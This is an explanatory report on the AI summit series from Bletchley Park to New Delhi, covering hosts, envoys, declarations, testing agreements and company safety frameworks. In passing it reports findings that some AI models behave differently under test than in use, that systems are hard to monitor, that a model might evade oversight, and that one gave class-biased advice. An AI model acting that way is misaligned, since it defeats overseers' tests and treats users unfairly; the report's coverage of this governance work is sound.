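# The hosts, envoys and sherpas of the AI summits, from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

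## How the AI summits work and who runs them

The AI summits are international meetings where governments, AI companies, researchers and civil society groups discuss the risks and uses of artificial intelligence. Rishi Sunak, then the British Prime Minister, started the series in November 2023 with a meeting on frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models at least as capable as the most advanced of the day. South Korea, France and India have hosted since. The summits have no underlying treaty or permanent secretariat, so each host government builds its own team, which largely decides the summit's focus.

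| Official name | Date and place | Host leader | Responsible minister | Sherpa or envoy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit | 1–2 November 2023, Bletchley Park | Rishi Sunak, Prime Minister | Michelle Donelan, Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology | Matt Clifford and Jonathan Black, Prime Minister's Representatives for the AI Safety Summit |
| AI Seoul Summit | 21–22 May 2024, Seoul and online | Yoon Suk Yeol, President (Sunak co-chaired) | Lee Jong Ho, Minister of Science and ICT (Donelan co-chaired) | None in the official programme |
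| AI Action Summit | 10–11 February 2025, Grand Palais, Paris | Emmanuel Macron, President (India co-chaired) | Clara Chappaz, Minister Delegate for AI and Digital Technologies | Anne Bouverot, Special Envoy of the French President to the AI Action Summit |
| AI Impact Summit | 16–21 February 2026, Bharat Mandapam, New Delhi | Narendra Modi, Prime Minister | Ashwini Vaishnaw, Minister of Electronics and Information Technology | Ministry officials, among them its Secretary, S. Krishnan |

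The last column is uneven because the governments staffed the job differently. Sunak and Macron each appointed personal representatives. For Seoul, the programme in the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists only the leaders and ministers who chaired the sessions. According to Rai's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), India's IT ministry organised the event through its IndiaAI Mission. AI Spectrum India reports that Krishnan, the ministry's Secretary, chaired the press briefing beforehand. Official Indian pages also differ on the dates. Digital India's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* gives the dates of the whole week of events, while NeGD's *AI Impact Summit 2026 Concludes with Adoption of New Delhi Declaration* gives 18–19 February for the summit itself.

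### What the host controls

The host chooses the summit's name, draws up the guest list, sets the agenda and supplies the draft of the joint text. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) lists 27 other countries and the European Union as Britain's guests at Bletchley Park. South Korea, which ran its summit jointly with Britain, kept the same list, according to CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit*. France then invited about 90 countries, according to *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit* (Dennis, Clifford and colleagues). Velasco and colleagues expect a summit with few guests to reach firmer commitments but to look like a rich countries' club. They think an open meeting gains legitimacy but may produce a weak text, because so many governments have to accept it.

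Velasco and colleagues observe that each summit's main focus has largely followed the host's national priorities. Bouverot's team divided the Paris summit into five themes: public interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance. Safety, the main subject at Bletchley Park, became part of trust. The preparations were fairly open. Partnership on AI, a non-profit with a seat on the Paris steering committee, recalls regular working groups and public calls for ideas, but it describes the move away from safety as the French government's choice.

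The declaration, the joint text that countries endorse, is drafted before any leader arrives. On 10 February 2026 the secretariat of the EU Council sent member states' delegations a revised draft, the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026). It opened with an Indian motto about welfare and happiness for all. India had already set the framing, though other governments could still bargain over the wording.

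### Sherpas and envoys

Diplomats call the person who does this bargaining a sherpa, after the Himalayan mountain guides. Velasco and colleagues define a sherpa as the personal representative of a head of state or government who prepares an international summit. The sherpa sounds out other governments, settles who will attend, and negotiates drafts until the leaders have little left to do but endorse one. An envoy does much the same work under a more public title.

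Sunak chose an investor, Matt Clifford, and a diplomat, Jonathan Black, to lead preparations for the AI Safety Summit. The UK government's *Experts to lead AI Safety Summit preparations* announced their appointment on 10 August 2023, less than twelve weeks before the summit. Clifford was chief executive of the start-up investor Entrepreneur First and chair of a state research funding agency. Black was a former deputy national security adviser who had been Britain's sherpa at the G7 and G20. They were to rally countries, companies and experts behind a shared approach to the risks of AI.

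Clifford described his role at a House of Commons hearing a week after the summit, transcribed in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023). He said that he and Black, Britain's two lead negotiators, were sherpas "hauled in from outside", and that he would leave that Friday, just as the series acquired its next two hosts. When an MP asked why he would not join Britain's new AI Safety Institute, a government body for testing advanced models, Clifford replied that he had "patient, but not infinitely patient, shareholders". Another MP asked whether a summit every six months required a permanent representative. Emran Mian, the senior official sitting beside Clifford, said the department had not decided. Clifford told the MPs they would have to ask Black whether he would stay on.

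Macron gave his envoy, Anne Bouverot, more time. She took on the Paris summit in March 2024, eleven months ahead, according to AFNU (2025), the French association for the United Nations. She chaired the board of the École normale supérieure and had just co-chaired the national commission on AI. The World Economic Forum's *Anne Bouverot* also lists two decades at the telecoms company Orange and a period running the mobile operators' trade body. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 31* (2025) gives her French title as the president's special envoy for the organisation of the summit. Her link to the president mattered abroad. Chappaz, the minister, ranked below a full minister, and Bouverot went to Beijing in November 2024 to secure Chinese participation. Dennis and colleagues single out the trip as well judged for a bureaucracy that needs long notice.

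### Why a declaration binds nobody

Countries that endorse a summit declaration take on no legal duties, unlike states that consent to be bound by a treaty, usually by ratifying it at home. When the MP Dawn Butler asked Clifford whether the Bletchley Declaration was binding, he called it a communiqué, "the sense of the countries", with no formal obligation beyond the public statement itself. Companies also promised at Bletchley Park to let governments test new models before release, but Clifford said they could in theory "renege and walk away from it tomorrow". *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* notes that the New Delhi Declaration is not binding either.

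This makes a declaration easy to join and easy to abandon. Britain got the United States and China to endorse one text in 2023 partly because, in Clifford's words, the drafters "had to keep the declaration relatively high-level". China endorsed that text at Bletchley but stayed out of the joint declaration in Seoul six months later, and no procedure existed for asking it why. A government that ignores a declaration it signed risks only embarrassment, and the next host decides whether anyone raises the matter.

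### How the later hosts took over

On the opening day of the first summit, the UK government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023) announced that South Korea would co-host a "mini virtual summit" within six months and that France would host the next in-person summit a year later. In the same release, the French presidency welcomed joint work to understand and respond to the risks of certain frontier models.

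A week later the MP Aaron Bell asked Clifford whether those two meetings would focus on safety or cover AI more widely. "It will be for the hosts", Clifford answered, adding that Britain had "pitched" the summits to both countries as AI safety summits and that both had accepted on that basis. Clifford was describing his own pitch, and Britain had an interest in presenting it that way, but the French statement of 1 November supports his account. France accepted a meeting about frontier risk, meaning serious harm from the most advanced models through misuse or loss of control.

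Still, the first half of his answer decided what followed. Britain had attached no charter to the offer, and a non-binding communiqué could not hold later hosts to the original subject. Seoul's organisers dropped "Safety" from the name but kept it on the programme alongside innovation and inclusivity. France chose "Action" and India chose "Impact", each for its own reasons. None of the three hosts broke an agreement. Mian had told the same hearing that Britain "set a lot of the tram lines" by going first, which was an overestimate of how far Britain's choices would guide later hosts.

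Hosts were still chosen just as informally. In January 2025, weeks before the Paris summit, nobody had announced the next host, and Dennis and colleagues could only guess that it would be India because India was co-chairing in Paris. Switzerland has since offered to host in 2027 and the United Arab Emirates in 2028.

### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report has continued through every change in the summits' name. Ministers at Bletchley Park agreed to commission it as a "State of the Science" report on advanced AI, and Britain persuaded Yoshua Bengio to chair it. Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for his work on deep learning. Mian told MPs that officials had already met him through an advisory board assembled by Ian Hogarth, the chair of the government's AI taskforce. Clifford said Bengio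 was chosen partly because he saw the urgency and would commit to finishing something before the next summit, whereas UN bodies tend to take longer.

Clifford also explained how the work is divided. Each participating country nominates experts for a panel, preferably academics and nobody with large commercial interests. He argued that all the countries can take part on equal terms because the experts come from outside government. Bengio convenes the panel and sets its agenda, and a small secretariat in the British technology department "will physically type the report". The model was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, though Clifford said he hesitated to press the analogy. The IPCC takes years over an assessment, while Bengio had six months for the first version. Governments approve the IPCC's summary for policymakers line by line,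 but they have no such veto over Bengio's report. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) states that the experts had full discretion over the content.

The panel's terms ruled out policy recommendations from the start. It was to summarise existing research and identify priorities for more. Both full editions kept to this, according to Ali in *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety* for the first and the legal blog Inside Privacy for the second. A newer UN scientific panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs, follows the same rule because policy advice could politicise its work, according to Mila, the Quebec research institute he founded. Rival governments can also back a report more easily if it makes no recommendations, but a host can then welcome the findings and do nothing about them.

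There have been four main publications so far:

- **May 2024, interim report.** Bengio's team published it for the opening of the Seoul summit, where ministers used it to discuss risks from current and near-future models.
- **January 2025, first full report.** Ninety-six experts sorted the dangers into malicious use, malfunctions and wider social effects. They also described an "evidence dilemma": a government that acts early may choose useless measures, and one that waits for proof may find that it is too late to act.
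- **October 2025, first "Key Update".** It covered reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, and new evidence that AI systems are hard to monitor and control. A second update followed before the next full report, because capabilities were changing too quickly for a yearly cycle.
- **February 2026, second full report.** More than 100 experts contributed, and 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU nominated panel members. They found no slowdown in progress and stronger evidence for several risks. Some models, they reported, behave differently under test than in use, which makes the tests less reliable.

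The United States did not back the second report. Bengio confirmed this when it came out on 3 February 2026, two weeks before the New Delhi summit, and said that American officials had commented on earlier drafts but declined to sign the final version. The US government gave no public reason, and the Department of Commerce, which the 2025 edition had named, did not respond to a request for comment. The officials may have objected to the content, or the decision may have been part of a general retreat from international commitments, since the United States had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January. Such a retreat cannot fully explain the decision, because the United States endorsed the New Delhi Declaration later in February. Britain, China and the EU all supported the report, so the immediate effect was largely symbolic. But most of the leading AI developers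 are American, and Bengio said that "the greater the consensus around the world, the better".

### Proposals for a formal structure

A week before the Paris summit, Velasco and colleagues published their memo on how to run the series. It came from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, and its 30 authors included Bengio and researchers from Google DeepMind, Tsinghua University and the Carnegie Endowment. They wanted to solve the problem that Clifford's answer had exposed. Every host could choose the subject and the guests, so there was no guarantee that promises made at one summit would be taken up at the next, and later hosts might know less about advanced AI than the first ones did.

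They proposed splitting each summit into two tracks. In the first, a core group of governments with significant AI capabilities, joined by the leading companies, would deal only with the governance of advanced AI and set its own agenda. The memo lists sixteen possible members, including the United States, China, India and the EU. The host would run the second track, which would be open and cover whatever public-interest themes it preferred. They also proposed a small semi-permanent secretariat and technical meetings between the annual summits. Core members would bid to host and choose the winner two years ahead, with the role rotating between regions. The past, present and next hosts would plan together, an arrangement known as a troika. The proposal also called for regular contact with the UN and the network of national AI safety institutes.

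The memo itself contains the best argument against all this. Presidents and prime ministers have put effort into these summits because they could shape them, and a rulebook might weaken the enthusiasm that made the series work. Climate summits grew out of a treaty that already had a secretariat, but governments would have to build an institution for the AI summits after the series had begun, and each would have to give up some freedom to do so. A core group of sixteen would also leave most countries out of the discussion of advanced AI. Dennis and colleagues suggest reducing that exclusion by having a leading AI state host jointly with another country.

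Governments have adopted little of it. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the UN's telecoms agency, describes a shift from ad hoc gatherings to "a more structured, recurring process". That is true of the summits' timing, but in July 2026 Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026) still found informal governance, host-driven agendas and an ad hoc secretariat in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, a follow-up to the memo. The clearest progress is in how hosts are named. The Emirates will co-chair the Geneva summit in 2027 and hold their own in 2028, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE to host 2028 AI Summit*. This gives them the two years' notice that the memo recommended, but they were not chosen by the vote it also recommended.

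## The British case for a summit on frontier risk: Bletchley Park and Seoul

Rishi Sunak promised a summit on AI safety in June 2023, about six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Clifford gave the fullest account of the reasons in his evidence to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. OpenAI had finished GPT-4, the model behind the paid version of ChatGPT, in the summer of 2022, at a rumoured cost of about $60 million. Clifford called the moment "the calm before the storm" and expected OpenAI and its rivals to release models in 2024 that had cost 10 to 100 times as much. More investment had so far produced more capable models, but nobody, including the engineers, could predict what a new model would be able to do. By default, the companies would offer it to a very wide public.

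Clifford also explained why the companies' own tests were not enough. OpenAI spent six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it, which he thought responsible. But he said a private company cannot test properly for the worst cyber and biological threats because it lacks the state's knowledge of them. OpenAI also had no serious competitor at the time, and Clifford expected commercial pressure to shorten the next round of tests. Sunak had made the same argument a week before the summit in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), saying that only the organisations developing AI were testing its safety and that Britain should not rely on them "marking their own homework".

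Sunak wanted the government to be able to test AI models before it wrote new laws. He asked how anyone could "write laws that make sense for something we don't yet fully understand", and announced that Britain would set up an AI Safety Institute, building on a £100 million taskforce. Clifford thought such a body could also give governments a way to talk to AI companies. He later told Time that governments had protocols for talking to one another, but until 2023 had none for talking to OpenAI or Anthropic.

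MPs on the committee doubted that testing alone would be enough. Greg Clark, the chair, pointed out that the government had left AI out of its new legislative programme, so Parliament could not legislate before 2025. Clifford expected the next generation of models in 2024, so ministers were describing an emergency while delaying legislation, their strongest tool. Their best defence was that the institute could start work at once and that regulators would need its measurements anyway.

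Donelan's version of the case was more commercial. On the eve of the summit she told technology executives at Google DeepMind's headquarters that the biggest risk was "missing out on all these incredible opportunities", as Perrigo (2023) reported in *U.K.'s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress*. She argued that hospitals and transport networks would never adopt AI if the public became afraid of it. Clifford agreed that people would only adopt AI they thought safe. Sunak expected leadership on safety to bring jobs and investment to Britain. These motives help explain why Britain was so keen to host, but the argument for independent testing does not depend on them.

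### Two days and two guest lists

Clifford and Black decided early to invite a broad group on the first day and a more selective one on the second. On 1 November, all 28 countries, including China, joined companies, academics and civil society groups in roundtables on the risks of frontier AI and who should deal with them. About 150 people attended over the two days, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023).

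On the second day, Donelan chaired a meeting of ministers from all 28 countries, again including China, and they agreed to commission Bengio's scientific report. China was not invited to a separate session on model testing, which Sunak chaired for the leading AI companies and what Clifford called "like-minded" countries.

The MP Aaron Bell asked Clifford whether China had refused to sign up to testing. Clifford said there had been no disagreement, because Britain had never meant to include China in the discussion of testing. He said Chinese and Western AI companies had no customers in each other's countries, so the two sides had no shared market to police. The tests would also be intrusive, so Britain wanted to work on them with countries that had long cooperated with it on security.

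### The invitation to China

The most public dispute before the summit was over whether China should attend. Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor as prime minister, wrote to ask him to withdraw the invitation. She said that "no reasonable person expects China to abide by anything agreed", according to HuffPost UK's *Liz Truss Savages Rishi Sunak For Inviting China To Artificial Intelligence Summit*, and accused Beijing of using technology to oppress millions of people. She wanted Britain to work with its allies instead. The invitation looked odd beside the rest of British policy. Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) noted that Britain had barred China's Huawei from its 5G network and officially described China as an "epoch-defining" challenge.

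Sunak replied in his October speech that there could be "no serious strategy for AI without at least trying to engage" all the leading AI powers. PoliticsHome reported that Clifford, writing in The House magazine, wanted a conversation that included "some countries with whom we have profound differences". Two days before the summit, Chatham House still thought China might withdraw, because Washington had just tightened controls on exports of advanced chips to the country.

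China attended the summit and signed the agreement. In his closing address, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Sunak recalled that some people had opposed the invitation and others had thought an agreement impossible. "Both were wrong," he said. He was right about the agreement, but Truss's prediction that China would not keep its word could not be tested, because the text contained no obligation that China could break. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the first day, gave a better reason for the invitation in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*. He argued that excluding China would not have slowed its AI development, and that rules made without China would not be global.

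### What the Bletchley Declaration contains

Two weeks before the summit, Sunak was pressing other governments to describe AI as capable of "catastrophic harm", according to *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023). He largely succeeded. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), which states that there is "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". The signatories traced the danger to intentional misuse or "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning that a system might not do what people want. They were most worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology.

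This warning takes up one paragraph of the Bletchley Declaration, which first lists housing, employment, education, health and justice among the areas where AI was in use and could do harm. The declaration calls fairness, privacy, human rights and the reduction of bias "critically important". It also supports helping developing countries build their own AI capacity, and says that regulation should be proportionate and favourable to innovation. At the summit, Britain and its partners announced £80 million for AI projects in Africa.

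The programme of work near the end of the text deals only with frontier risk, which makes the order of priorities clearer. Governments agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of this risk and to develop national policies in response, including tests and more openness from companies. They set no deadlines, and each country could classify risks in its own way. Martin found the text relatively thin on detail. But the United States and China were endorsing a common description of these dangers for the first time, and Clifford said that even the meaning of "frontier AI" had been contentious when the drafting began.

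### The testing agreement

At the close, Sunak announced that governments would test new models before companies released them. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement from his session, lists the EU and ten national governments: those of the G7 members, Australia, South Korea and Singapore. Clifford told MPs that nine companies had signed up. Seven of them had already made voluntary safety promises to the White House, and Britain added the French start-up Mistral and Elon Musk's xAI. The statement lists ten companies because it counts Google and Google DeepMind separately.

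The participants' wording was more cautious than Sunak's. They recognised "the importance of bringing together governments and actors developing AI" to collaborate on testing, and accepted that new models should be assessed before and after release. Governments would see to the external testing of models developed in their own countries. The statement does not commit any company to hand over a particular model, and it would not stop the release of a model that did badly. The summary that Britain wrote as chair contains the plainer promise that companies would "support the next iteration of their models to undergo appropriate independent evaluation".

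It was also unclear how much of this was new. Perrigo noted that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had agreed in June to give Britain early or priority access to their models, and that Sunak did not explain what had changed. Clifford gave some of the missing detail a week later. Britain wanted to test each model in the form the public would get, which meant a chatbot as a chatbot and an openly released model in full. It was not asking for the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The companies would not train later versions on the testers' questions, which might reveal what worried the security services. Britain was still negotiating the contracts with the first three companies.

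### What the other delegations wanted

Kamala Harris, the US Vice President, gave her main speech at the American embassy in London on the summit's first day. In *Remarks by the Vice President on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), she said that AI safety had to cover "the full spectrum of AI risk". She accepted that AI-made bioweapons and large cyberattacks could threaten humanity. But she described a pensioner who loses his health cover because of a faulty algorithm, and asked, "is that not existential for him?" She also disagreed with Sunak about the law. She said companies' voluntary promises were only a first step, because without regulation some companies would put profit ahead of the public.

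Gina Raimondo, the US Commerce Secretary, kept closer to the British agenda. In her *Remarks by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo at the AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), she announced a separate American institute within NIST, the government's standards agency, and promised a formal partnership with the British one, which she and Donelan signed in April 2024. Some observers thought the Americans had upstaged their hosts, since President Biden had also issued an executive order on AI that week. Martin thought the summit had pushed the US government to act. Britain needed an American partner because most of the companies in Sunak's session were American, and the testing statement made each government responsible for the models developed in its own country.

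Wu Zhaohui, China's vice minister of science and technology, shared the opening stage with Raimondo. He said that countries of every size had "equal rights to develop and use AI", according to Reuters. *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* (Henshall, 2023) reported that the analyst Bill Drexel took this as a reference to the American chip controls. Wu also defended the open release of AI models for anyone to download and adapt, a practice that benefits China. His delegation asked for developing countries to have more say in AI governance and for governments to give development and security equal weight, according to Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit*.

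Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the European Commission, attended for the EU, and the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, joined on the second day. The EU was then finishing its AI Act, a broad law of the kind Sunak had ruled out for the time being. In *Remarks of President von der Leyen at the Bletchley Park AI Safety Summit* (2023), she urged governments to "learn from the past, and act fast". She also welcomed the scientific report, having herself called for a body like the UN's climate panel. Clifford told MPs that Britain and the EU differed on regulation in general but agreed closely on frontier safety.

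### Did the summit neglect present harms?

Harris's speech supported a complaint researchers had been making for weeks. In Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit*, experts said the government cared too much about speculative catastrophes and too little about harm AI was already doing. Amba Kak, who runs the AI Now Institute, a research group, saw "a complete industry capture of this conversation". She worried that companies would help write rules that entrenched their own position. Vidushi Marda, a delegate based in Bangalore, asked why most of the civil society groups came from Britain and the United States.

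Martin's objection was more practical and came from his own field. He wrote that governments had spent years preparing for a "cyber Pearl Harbor" that never came, while ordinary software flaws let criminals steal data on an industrial scale. He feared that a fixation on extinction would divert effort in the same way.

Clifford denied that the summit had left these subjects out. He counted bias, election interference and misinformation as safety issues, and he rejected the division into short-term and long-term risks because the models he worried about were perhaps a year away. He also described a demonstration at one of the roundtables, in which government researchers asked a model for advice and changed only the hints about the user's social class. The model gave less ambitious advice when the hints suggested a working-class user. He responded to concerns about industry capture by saying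 that Britain was asking for access to the largest companies' models and leaving small firms alone.

His answer disproves the claim that Britain excluded present harms, but it does not show that they got equal treatment. Clifford said the focus was "in particular on catastrophic risk", and the results he was proudest of, such as the testing agreement and the scientific report, mainly concerned frontier models. Britain left bias in hiring or housing to its existing regulators, and when Clark asked whether the Electoral Commission had the powers to deal with deepfakes, Emran Mian could not tell him. Kak welcomed what she saw as a late widening of the agenda. The critics seem to have got present harms into the Declaration, but not a programme of work to address them.

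### Seoul widens the agenda

Several participants at Bletchley wanted to turn the companies' promises into law. Some suggested that in certain cases governments should presume a model dangerous until its developer proved it safe, or begin testing while the model was still in training. According to the UK government's summary, participants agreed to return to these ideas at the next summits, in South Korea and France.

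At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, President Yoon and Sunak chaired an online session for leaders, and Lee and Donelan chaired a ministers' meeting in Seoul the next day. Henry de Zoete, Sunak's adviser on AI, was co-lead negotiator. South Korea, which had added innovation and inclusivity to the agenda, had large technology companies of its own, among them Samsung and Naver, and Yoon had been promoting a wider set of principles for digital society since before Bletchley. The two governments produced three main results:

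- **The Seoul Declaration.** Ten countries and the EU treated safety, innovation and inclusivity as connected goals. They were the same governments that had attended Sunak's testing session at Bletchley Park. They also backed cooperation between their AI safety institutes, which became an international network later that year.
- **The ministerial statement.** Twenty-seven countries and the EU agreed to work on defining when a model's risks become severe. Their examples included a model that helps someone build a chemical or biological weapon and one that evades human oversight. China attended the ministers' meeting but did not sign.
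- **The Frontier AI Safety Commitments.** Sixteen companies made voluntary promises about severe risks. They included the Chinese developer Zhipu AI and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates, as well as the best-known American companies.

Frontier risk stayed on the wider agenda at Seoul, where the company commitments went further than anything agreed at Bletchley. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit in February 2025, setting thresholds beyond which a risk became intolerable and explaining how it would stay below them. If it could not, it would not develop or deploy the model. This resembles the idea, raised at Bletchley, that a developer should have to prove a model safe. But the companies would still choose the thresholds and judge for themselves whether they had crossed them.

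### How far the companies kept their promises

By March 2025, ten of the original sixteen signatories had published frontier safety policies, according to METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models. The other two companies on its list, Nvidia and Magic, had joined later. Mistral and Zhipu were among the signatories missing from the list. Elon Musk's xAI had only a draft ready for the Paris deadline and did not publish a full framework until August.

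The frameworks were poor by the standards of other dangerous industries. SaferAI, a French non-profit, assessed the twelve frameworks in late 2025 against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in those industries, and gave them scores from 8% to 35%. A company that matched the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. The scores measure the written frameworks, and a company might behave better or worse than its document. The second full International AI Safety Report also counted twelve companies that had issued or updated frameworks during 2025, and noted that most such risk management was still voluntary.

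Companies' conduct has been harder to check. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro in March without publishing detailed safety information at the same time. Google said it was honouring its commitments, and no summit body existed to settle the dispute.

Legislators have since taken up the central promise. A California law passed in September 2025 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, or face fines. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for a similar document from its signatories. Some participants at Bletchley expected voluntary promises to become law eventually, but Britain, which collected the first of them, has not passed such a law.

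## The French case for action, and the American and British refusals in Paris

Emmanuel Macron wanted the Paris summit to attract AI investment to France and to start projects that would make the technology useful to more people. The word "Action" in the summit's name suited both aims. The participants wrote in their joint statement that they had "launched concrete actions to advance the public interest", and companies, foundations and governments announced many of these during the meeting on 10 and 11 February 2025.

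The leaders met at the end of what AFNU calls a week of action for AI, which also included scientific conferences and a cultural weekend. More than 1,000 people from over 100 countries came, several times as many as at Bletchley Park. Jeremy Kahn, Fortune's AI editor, called it an "AI festival" with corporate side events and a late-night dance party.

### Macron's argument

Macron closed the first day with a speech aimed largely at investors, *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2025). He said that a good friend across the ocean liked to say "drill, baby, drill", but in France it was "plug, baby, plug". France, he said, had trained people, 35 sites ready for data centres and plenty of low-carbon nuclear electricity. He added that it had exported 90 terawatt-hours the year before, so it could power the new centres without taking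 electricity from households.

He admitted that Europe was usually too slow. He said France would approve data centres the way it had rebuilt Notre-Dame after the fire, with one person in charge and a fixed deadline. He also wanted the EU to simplify its rules and "synchronize with the rest of the world", and urged European companies to buy European AI.

In this speech, Macron promised to protect copyright, human creativity and children, and he left "smart regulation" for the leaders to discuss the next day. He did not mention extinction, loss of control or any other catastrophe. He wanted Europe to catch up while keeping its own social model, and the two aims fit together because a continent that imports all its AI has little say in how companies build it. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just released a model that rivalled OpenAI's o1, which made catching up look more realistic.

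Anne Bouverot, who had prepared the summit as Macron's envoy, stressed the environment in her opening address, saying that AI's "current trajectory is unsustainable". The French answer was cleaner electricity, which Macron was also promoting.

Clara Chappaz, the minister, had run La French Tech, the state's programme for start-ups, before she joined the government in September 2024. Ten days before the summit, the government announced INESIA, a French institute for evaluating AI. It brought together existing state bodies and had a far smaller budget than the British institute, but it meant France had not given up testing. At the summit, safety came under the "trust" theme.

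### What India changed

Macron said he had asked Narendra Modi to co-chair because both believed in AI "at the service of humanity", and because he wanted to work with American, Chinese and Indian companies regardless of geopolitics. In his speech, Modi called for wider access to the technology, especially in the Global South. According to the United Nations, Secretary-General António Guterres supported him and warned of a world of AI "haves" and "have-nots".

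India also shared the preparatory work. Abhishek Singh of the Indian IT ministry and Henri Verdier of the French foreign ministry led a working group on AI governance, which they described in their *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*. Its members were 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society groups. They met for seven months to find points of agreement and map what AI governance needed, from technical standards to safety frameworks and ethics guidelines. Britain had invited developing countries to Bletchley Park but had not given any of them joint control of the preparations.

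### The money and the new institutions

| Initiative | Who was behind it | Size or task |
|---|---|---|
| Investment in France | Private investors, French and foreign | €109 billion over several years |
| InvestAI | European Commission | €200 billion, including €20 billion for very large computing centres |
| EU AI Champions Initiative | More than 60 European companies | €150 billion over five years |
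| Current AI | Governments, philanthropies and companies | $400 million for public-interest datasets and open-source tools |
| Coalition for Sustainable AI | France, the UN Environment Programme and the ITU | Reducing AI's environmental cost and using AI to cut emissions |
| Observatory on energy, AI and data centres | International Energy Agency | Data on AI's electricity use |

These figures are pledges. The United Arab Emirates, which was to finance a giant data centre campus, and the Canadian investment firm Brookfield together accounted for at least €50 billion of the French total. Current AI's endowment was less than 0.5 per cent of the sum Macron announced for data centres and other private projects.

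Nine countries, including Kenya, Nigeria, Morocco, Chile and India, founded the public-interest platform behind Current AI to help governments and non-profits that cannot pay for their own data and computing power. The participants also favoured open models, which help poorer countries. This suited France too, whose leading AI company, Mistral, releases many of its models openly.

CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* concludes that the format made consensus much harder to reach but served France's aim of attracting investment.

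### The Paris statement

The joint text, the Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), addresses safety in the fifth of its six paragraphs. That paragraph opens with the principle that the benefits of AI depend on "advancing Trust and Safety". The signatories then "commend" the Bletchley and Seoul summits but merely "note" the voluntary commitments made there. Their only promises for the future are to keep addressing AI's risks to "information integrity" and to continue work on transparency.

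The Paris text omits the Bletchley warnings about catastrophic harm, loss of control, cybersecurity and biotechnology. It also omits the term "frontier AI" and does not mention the International AI Safety Report, although Bengio's team had published the report's first full edition less than two weeks earlier. It refers instead to a scientific panel that the UN was planning. The word "safe" still appears, but mainly in lists of qualities that AI should have, beside "ethical", "inclusive" and "trustworthy".

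The Bletchley Declaration had touched on many of these wider subjects, but the 2023 plan of work dealt only with frontier risk. That plan changed in Paris, where governments agreed to study AI's effects on energy and employment. They also opposed market concentration, which obviously mattered to countries without a giant AI company.

Counts of the signatories vary. CSIS gives 61 countries and regional blocs, AL24 News' *61 Countries Sign Declaration on AI at Paris Summit* (2025) 61 countries, and HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* 64 signatories. The Élysée caused some of the confusion, because its first list included Estonia twice, left out Cambodia and mixed governments with organisations such as the OECD and Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. The corrected list, in the Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et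 inclusive* (2025), has 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission.

Of the 28 countries that had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, 22 signed in Paris, including China. The United States, Britain, Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye did not.

### Vance's speech

US Vice President JD Vance spoke on 11 February, three weeks after taking office. He told the other leaders that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025) lists his four aims: to make American AI the world's standard, avoid excessive regulation, keep AI free of ideological bias, and make sure it benefits workers.

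His main claim was that countries would succeed in AI by building power plants and chip factories. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," he said (The Washington Times, 2025). He also warned that too much regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off.

Vance also argued in his *Remarks* (2025) that when a large, established company asks for safety rules, governments should ask whether the rules would help the public or the company. Amba Kak had raised much the same suspicion before Bletchley, but she wanted stronger public control of the companies, whereas Vance wanted governments to hold back.

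Vance then complained that American companies already had to follow the EU's Digital Services Act, which governs online content, and its privacy law, the GDPR, which he said burdened smaller firms with legal costs. Adamson and Madhani (2025) reported the speech as a rebuke to European efforts to curb AI's risks. But Macron himself had promised simpler rules the evening before. Both men thought Europe was too slow, but they differed over whose companies should profit once it moved faster.

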